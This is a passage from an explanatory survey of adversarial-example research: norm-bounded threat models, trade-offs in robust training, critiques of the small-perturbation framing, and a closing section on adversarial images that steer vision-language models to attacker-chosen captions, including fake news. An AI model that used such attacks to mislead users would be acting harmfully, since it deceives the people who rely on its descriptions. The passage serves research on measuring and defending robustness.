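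Schott and colleagues proposed ABS, which compares an image with a learned model of each digit, and Binary-ABS, which rounds the image first. ABS kept 80% accuracy against l2 attacks and 78% against changes to 12 pixels, but only 8% against l-infinity attacks with a budget of 0.3. Binary-ABS kept 77% against the same l-infinity attacks but only 39% against l2 attacks. Gradients are hard to compute for these classifiers, so these accuracies may be too high, as the researchers acknowledge.

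### Why several sets at once are hard

Tramèr and Boneh prove that, for some data, no classifier can resist both l-infinity and l1 attacks. In their example, the label $y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature $x_0$ usually equals the label. Each of $d$ weak features follows a normal distribution with mean $y\eta$ and variance 1, where $\eta = \alpha/\sqrt{d}$ for some constant $\alpha$.

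With 10,000 weak features and $\alpha = 3$, η is 0.03. A single weak feature is nearly useless, but their sum has a mean of 300 or −300 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the correct label 99.9% of the time. There are two obvious classifiers:

- The sign of the strong feature resists any l-infinity change smaller than 1. An l1 change of 2 can flip it.
- The sign of the sum resists an l1 change of 2, which only moves the sum from 300 to 298. An l-infinity change of 0.06 moves all the means from 0.03 to −0.03 and makes the weak features point to the wrong label.

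Combining the features doesn't help. If the l-infinity attacker reverses the weak features of an input with label 1, the strong feature still points to 1 but the weak ones now point to −1. If the l1 attacker flips the strong feature of an input with label −1, the altered input has the same distribution as the first, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The same happens with the labels exchanged. The accuracies under these two attacks therefore add up to 100% and average 50%, which a classifier could match by always answering 1.

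Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar, slightly weaker result for l-infinity changes combined with rotations and shifts. Real images are much more complicated than the examples in their proofs, and Tramèr and Boneh don't take the proofs as evidence that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice.

They measured the trade-off by training networks on several attacks. The better of their two methods generates one adversarial example per attack type and trains on whichever has the highest loss. For CIFAR-10, the budgets were 4/255 for l-infinity and 7.84 for l1:

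| Trained against | Unaltered | l-infinity attack | l1 attack | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| l1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

If a single network could match each specialist on its own attack, and the vulnerable images overlapped as much as possible, the last column would reach 66.2%. The network that covered both sets fell about 5 points short of that. Robust accuracy under l-infinity alone has risen a lot since 2019, so the absolute figures are dated, but the comparison is fair because the three networks had the same architecture.

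On MNIST, a network trained against l-infinity, l1 and l2 attacks together had 52.4% accuracy against all three. The best networks trained against a single type of attack had 91.1%, 78.5% and 71.8% against their respective types, so the combined network was about 19 points below the lowest of these. It had learned the threshold filters again, so the l1 and l2 attacks used in training followed gradients that didn't lead to adversarial examples. Training against a strong gradient attack can thus produce gradient masking, which researchers had thought unlikely.

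An attacker can also mix changes, spending part of the budget on a rotation and the rest on pixel values. Against a linear classifier, mixing two norms doesn't help the attacker. If the full l-infinity budget lowers the margin by $a$ and the full l1 budget by $b$, then spending a share $s$ on the first and the rest on the second lowers it by $sa + (1-s)b$, which is never more than the larger of $a$ and $b$. This limit doesn't hold for rotations. On networks trained against both types of change, mixing l-infinity changes with rotations and shifts lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10. Mixing l-infinity with l1 on CIFAR-10 lowered it only from 61.1% to 58.0%.

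### Sets based on perceptual distance

Instead of adding up separate sets, researchers can try to define one that follows human perception more closely. In 2020, Cassidy Laidlaw, Sahil Singla and Soheil Feizi proposed measuring distance inside a neural network. Let $\phi(x)$ be the suitably scaled outputs of the network's internal layers for an image $x$. The attack set is then every valid image $z$ with

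$$\|\phi(z) - \phi(x)\|_2 \le \varepsilon.$$

Checking whether an image belongs to this set takes one run of the network. Searching the set is much harder than searching a box, because clipping no longer gives the nearest allowed point and a sign step is no longer the best move on a linear loss. One attack starts without a hard limit on distance. It maximises the loss minus a penalty for distance beyond ε, increases the penalty if the result is too far away, and then moves the image back towards the original until it is inside the set.

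The set also depends on which network measures the distance. That network can have adversarial examples of its own, so two images may be close by its measure but look different to a person. Replacing it with a better network would change the benchmark, while an l-infinity budget of 8/255 means the same thing in every paper.

Another approach is to test a model on attacks left out of its training, to see whether its robustness carries over to new kinds of change. Daniel Kang and colleagues proposed a suite of such unforeseen attacks in 2019, including simulated fog and snow and elastic distortions. Each attack has its own parameters, such as the pattern of the fog, and the attacker uses gradients to find the values that raise the loss most. But fog and elastic distortion have no common unit of size, so someone has to decide which strengths are comparable. The average score also depends on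 which attacks the suite includes.

### Do attackers need small changes?

All these sets start from a given image and limit how far the attacker may move from it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that real attackers seldom face such a restriction. They sort attackers by what they are free to do:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
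|---|---|
| A given input with changes that nobody can detect | No convincing case found |
| A given input with any changes that keep its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Any input that doesn't look suspicious | Disguising a face while guards are watching |
| Any input that carries a certain content | Spam or malware |
| Any input at all | Unlocking a stolen phone |

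Some attackers have no reason to keep each pixel within eight levels of an original. Someone streaming a pirated boxing match can crop the picture or add a strange border to get past the filter, because viewers will put up with either to see the match, and spammers can write a message from scratch.

Papers on defences often mention a stop sign with subtle changes that fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could knock the sign over or cover it with a bag, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway. An altered cheque or licence plate may fool the machine, but a person can review the image later, so an attacker would do better with a method that also fools people.

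"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" describes a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered images until the model makes a mistake. Robust training often makes this attack easier. The wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues mislabelled 4.8% of unaltered images after ordinary training and 12.7% after PGD training.

Gilmer and colleagues tested the defended MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues with changes that fall outside its l-infinity ball but leave the digit readable. Changing only background pixels away from the digit reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. Drawing a line across the image in a random direction caused an error after a median of six tries, without access to the weights. Increasing ε enough to cover these changes would also bring images of other digits, which have different correct labels, into the ball.

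### The replies

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with part of it. He argued that a model's error rate on ordinary test images isn't a good guide to its security, because some errors are much easier to exploit than others. An attacker benefits most from errors that are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models. FGSM examples have these properties even though they make up a negligible share of all possible images. He also defended the study of small changes as basic research that may help with security later.

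He suggested choosing a model by how often an attacker is likely to be present. If a share $q$ of inputs comes from an attacker, the robust model makes fewer errors overall when its gain on those inputs outweighs its loss on the rest. For the wide CIFAR-10 network, PGD training costs 7.9 points of clean accuracy and gains 42.3 points under a 20-step attack. The two balance when

$$42.3\,q = 7.9\,(1 - q),$$

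which gives $q$ = 15.7%. This calculation counts every error as equally harmful, and it assumes that the attacker stays inside the ball. It also needs a reliable robust accuracy. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a plot on which adversarial logit pairing is worthwhile if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time, but the plot uses a ten-step attack, and stronger attacks later found many more errors in a released network trained with that method.

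Testing inside the ball can also expose weaknesses that matter against attackers with more freedom. An attacker who may make any change that preserves an image's content may also make the small changes that preserve it, so a model that fails on those fails against this attacker too. Passing the test is little evidence that the model withstands the attacker's other options, and training to pass it can make some of them more effective, as in the MNIST results for shifted digits.

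The objection applies most strongly to papers that present higher robust accuracy as a security gain without naming an attacker, and much less to work that uses the ball to study how networks fail.

### Vision-language models

The ball fits an attack best if the attacker can set pixel values directly, has to start from a particular image, and needs the change to go unnoticed by people who see the image. For example, someone could post an altered photograph online, and an honest user could then ask a vision-language model to describe it. The user is the victim, so visible tampering might give the attack away.

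*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Christian Schlarmann and Matthias Hein in which changes of just 1/255 could make the model OpenFlamingo produce captions chosen by the attacker, including fake news. Attackers may not need the target's weights. In another study the paper cites, altered images made Google's Bard give wrong descriptions 22% of the time, and the images also worked on GPT-4V 45% of the time.

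Fox and colleagues ran their own tests on two open models, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision. They used 500 questions about photographs, kept each question fixed and altered the photograph with untargeted PGD:

| Budget | LLaVA | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 42.8% |
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 36.2% |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 33.0% |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 37.4% |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 31.4% |

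They conclude that Llama was the more robust of the two in this setup because its accuracy fell less, but the attack was probably too weak to support that conclusion. Every image allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 128/255, so accuracy under the best attack can't rise with the budget, yet Llama's rose from 33.0% to 37.4%. At 255/255, the attacker can replace the photograph with any picture, yet LLaVA still answered half the questions correctly.

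Some of those answers may not have needed the picture. A model can often guess the answer to a yes-or-no question, and the scoring accepted partial matches with any of several human answers. The search was also short, with 5 steps at the smallest budget and 30 at the largest. At 2/255, the steps could move a value by only 2.5 levels in total, so a random start at one end of the four-level interval could not reach the other end.

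Llama's low clean accuracy also makes its smaller drop hard to interpret, because a model that already gets more than half the questions wrong has fewer correct answers to lose. Meta had reported 75.2% on the full dataset, and Fox and colleagues suspect that their own prompts or image processing explain most of the difference.

A suitable budget can also depend on the question asked about an image. Changing every value by up to eight levels is unlikely to alter the right answer to "Is there a horse?", but it could erase faint writing on a sign in the same photograph and so change the answer to a question about the sign.
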